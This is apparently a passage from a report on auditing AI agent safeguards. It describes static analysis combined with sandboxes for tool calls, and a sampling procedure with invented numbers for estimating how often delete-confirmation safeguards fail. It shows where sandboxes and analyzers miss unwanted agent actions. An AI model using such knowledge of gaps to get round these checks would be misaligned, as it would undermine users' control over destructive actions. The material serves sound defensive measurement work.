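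5. When the model calls the tool, the application sends the policy along with the call. If the network transmission still has no sandbox and the policy forbids network traffic, the application refuses the call. Otherwise the tool runs, and the sandbox blocks any write outside the permitted folder.

The fourth step matters most for declared safeguards. A developer can install a sandbox library, mention it in the documentation and still forget to use it for one operation. The analyzer would find that operation without anyone triggering it.

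Adam and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from three scenarios, each with one version in which the agent did what the user intended and another in which it did something unwanted:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

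Code analysis alone blocked a change the user wanted to make to a settings file because it could not rule out that the tool would write somewhere else. The fixed sandbox also blocked the change because its rules protect that type of file.

The researchers designed the three test scenarios themselves, so the scenarios can illustrate the idea but cannot show how often it works. The tests assumed that someone supplies a correct policy for each request. The prototype analyzes only Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals with Python and JavaScript, where it is harder to determine what a program might do. The analysis also does not extend into shell commands, databases or web services. For a remote tool, the user would need proof that the server runs the code that the analyzer examined.

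### A combined procedure

An auditor can estimate a failure rate by screening every scaffold with static analysis, which sorts them into flagged and unflagged groups, and then running a random sample from each group. The following example uses invented numbers.

1. The auditor lists 1,000 scaffolds that declare a confirmation before deleting a file. All of them declare it, so the result will be a rate of failed safeguards and not of missing ones.

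2. A static analyzer screens all 1,000. It flags 120 in which it finds a route to deletion that seems to skip the confirmation. At 3.8 seconds each, the screening takes about an hour.

3. The auditor randomly selects 60 of the 120 flagged scaffolds and 110 of the 880 unflagged ones.

4. The auditor installs each selected scaffold and first makes sure that the test deletion would succeed without the confirmation. A script then attempts the same set of deletions in every scaffold, and nobody approves them. If any of the files disappears, the safeguard has failed.

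5. The auditor applies the failure rate in each sample to the group it came from.

Suppose the tests give these results:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds | 120 | 880 |
| Tested | 60 | 110 |
| Failed | 45 (75%) | 11 (10%) |
| Estimated failures in the group | 90 | 88 |

The estimate for all 1,000 scaffolds is:

120 × 45/60 + 880 × 11/110 = 90 + 88 = 178, or 17.8%

Almost half of the failures are in scaffolds that the analyzer passed. An auditor who tested only flagged scaffolds would have confirmed a precision of 75% and might have reported 90 failures, a failure rate of 9%. Because those tests exclude the unflagged scaffolds, their results are consistent with any total from about 90 to 970 failures.

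The auditor could correct the count of 90 by dividing it by the analyzer's recall, but that recall (90/178, or 51%) is known only because the auditor also tested unflagged scaffolds. Pooling the flagged and unflagged samples (56 failures in 170 tests, or 33%) would overstate the failure rate, because flagged scaffolds are overrepresented in the tests.

Even a low rate of threats among unflagged skills can mean many missed threats. Pandey and colleagues read 140 randomly chosen skills that their scanner had not flagged and found no threats, which puts the upper bound on that rate at about 2.1%. With 5,971 unflagged skills, the scanner could still have missed up to about 125 threats, compared with the 338 skills it flagged. They also describe an earlier study of 98,380 skills that ran only the 4,287 that static analysis had found suspicious. Running only those skills can confirm individual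 cases, but it cannot show how many threats the screening missed.

In the invented example, the standard error of the overall rate is:

√(0.12² × 0.75 × 0.25/60 + 0.88² × 0.10 × 0.90/110) ≈ 0.026

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 23%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, because it is so much larger. Running 60 more tests on unflagged scaffolds would reduce the margin to 4.2 points, compared with 4.9 if the auditor ran them on the remaining flagged scaffolds.

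Screening with static analysis improves the estimate only modestly. Testing 170 scaffolds chosen at random from all 1,000, without screening, would give a margin of error of about 5.8 points. The larger benefit is that the combined procedure finds 56 failing scaffolds to report to their maintainers, whereas the random sample would find about 30. A more accurate analyzer would improve the estimate more.

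Some scaffolds will not start, and replacing them with ones that do could bias the result, since poorly maintained software may also have worse safeguards. Suppose 20 of the 110 unflagged scaffolds could not run, and 9 of the other 90 failed. The failure rate in the sample is 9 in 110 if all 20 have working safeguards and 29 in 110 if none do. The estimated total then lies between 162 and 322 even before sampling error, and the auditor should publish that range. The 20 scaffolds that could not run would create more uncertainty than sampling error, so getting them to run may be more useful than additional tests.

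The estimate still omits failures on routes the script did not try. To reduce this gap, the auditor can read the code of the 170 selected scaffolds before testing them and add any deletion routes missing from the standard set. The auditor should do this for both flagged and unflagged scaffolds, because searching the flagged ones more thoroughly would make the analyzer look more accurate than it is. The auditor can also use the 11 failures the analyzer missed to write new rules for it, but measuring the improved version requires a new sample.
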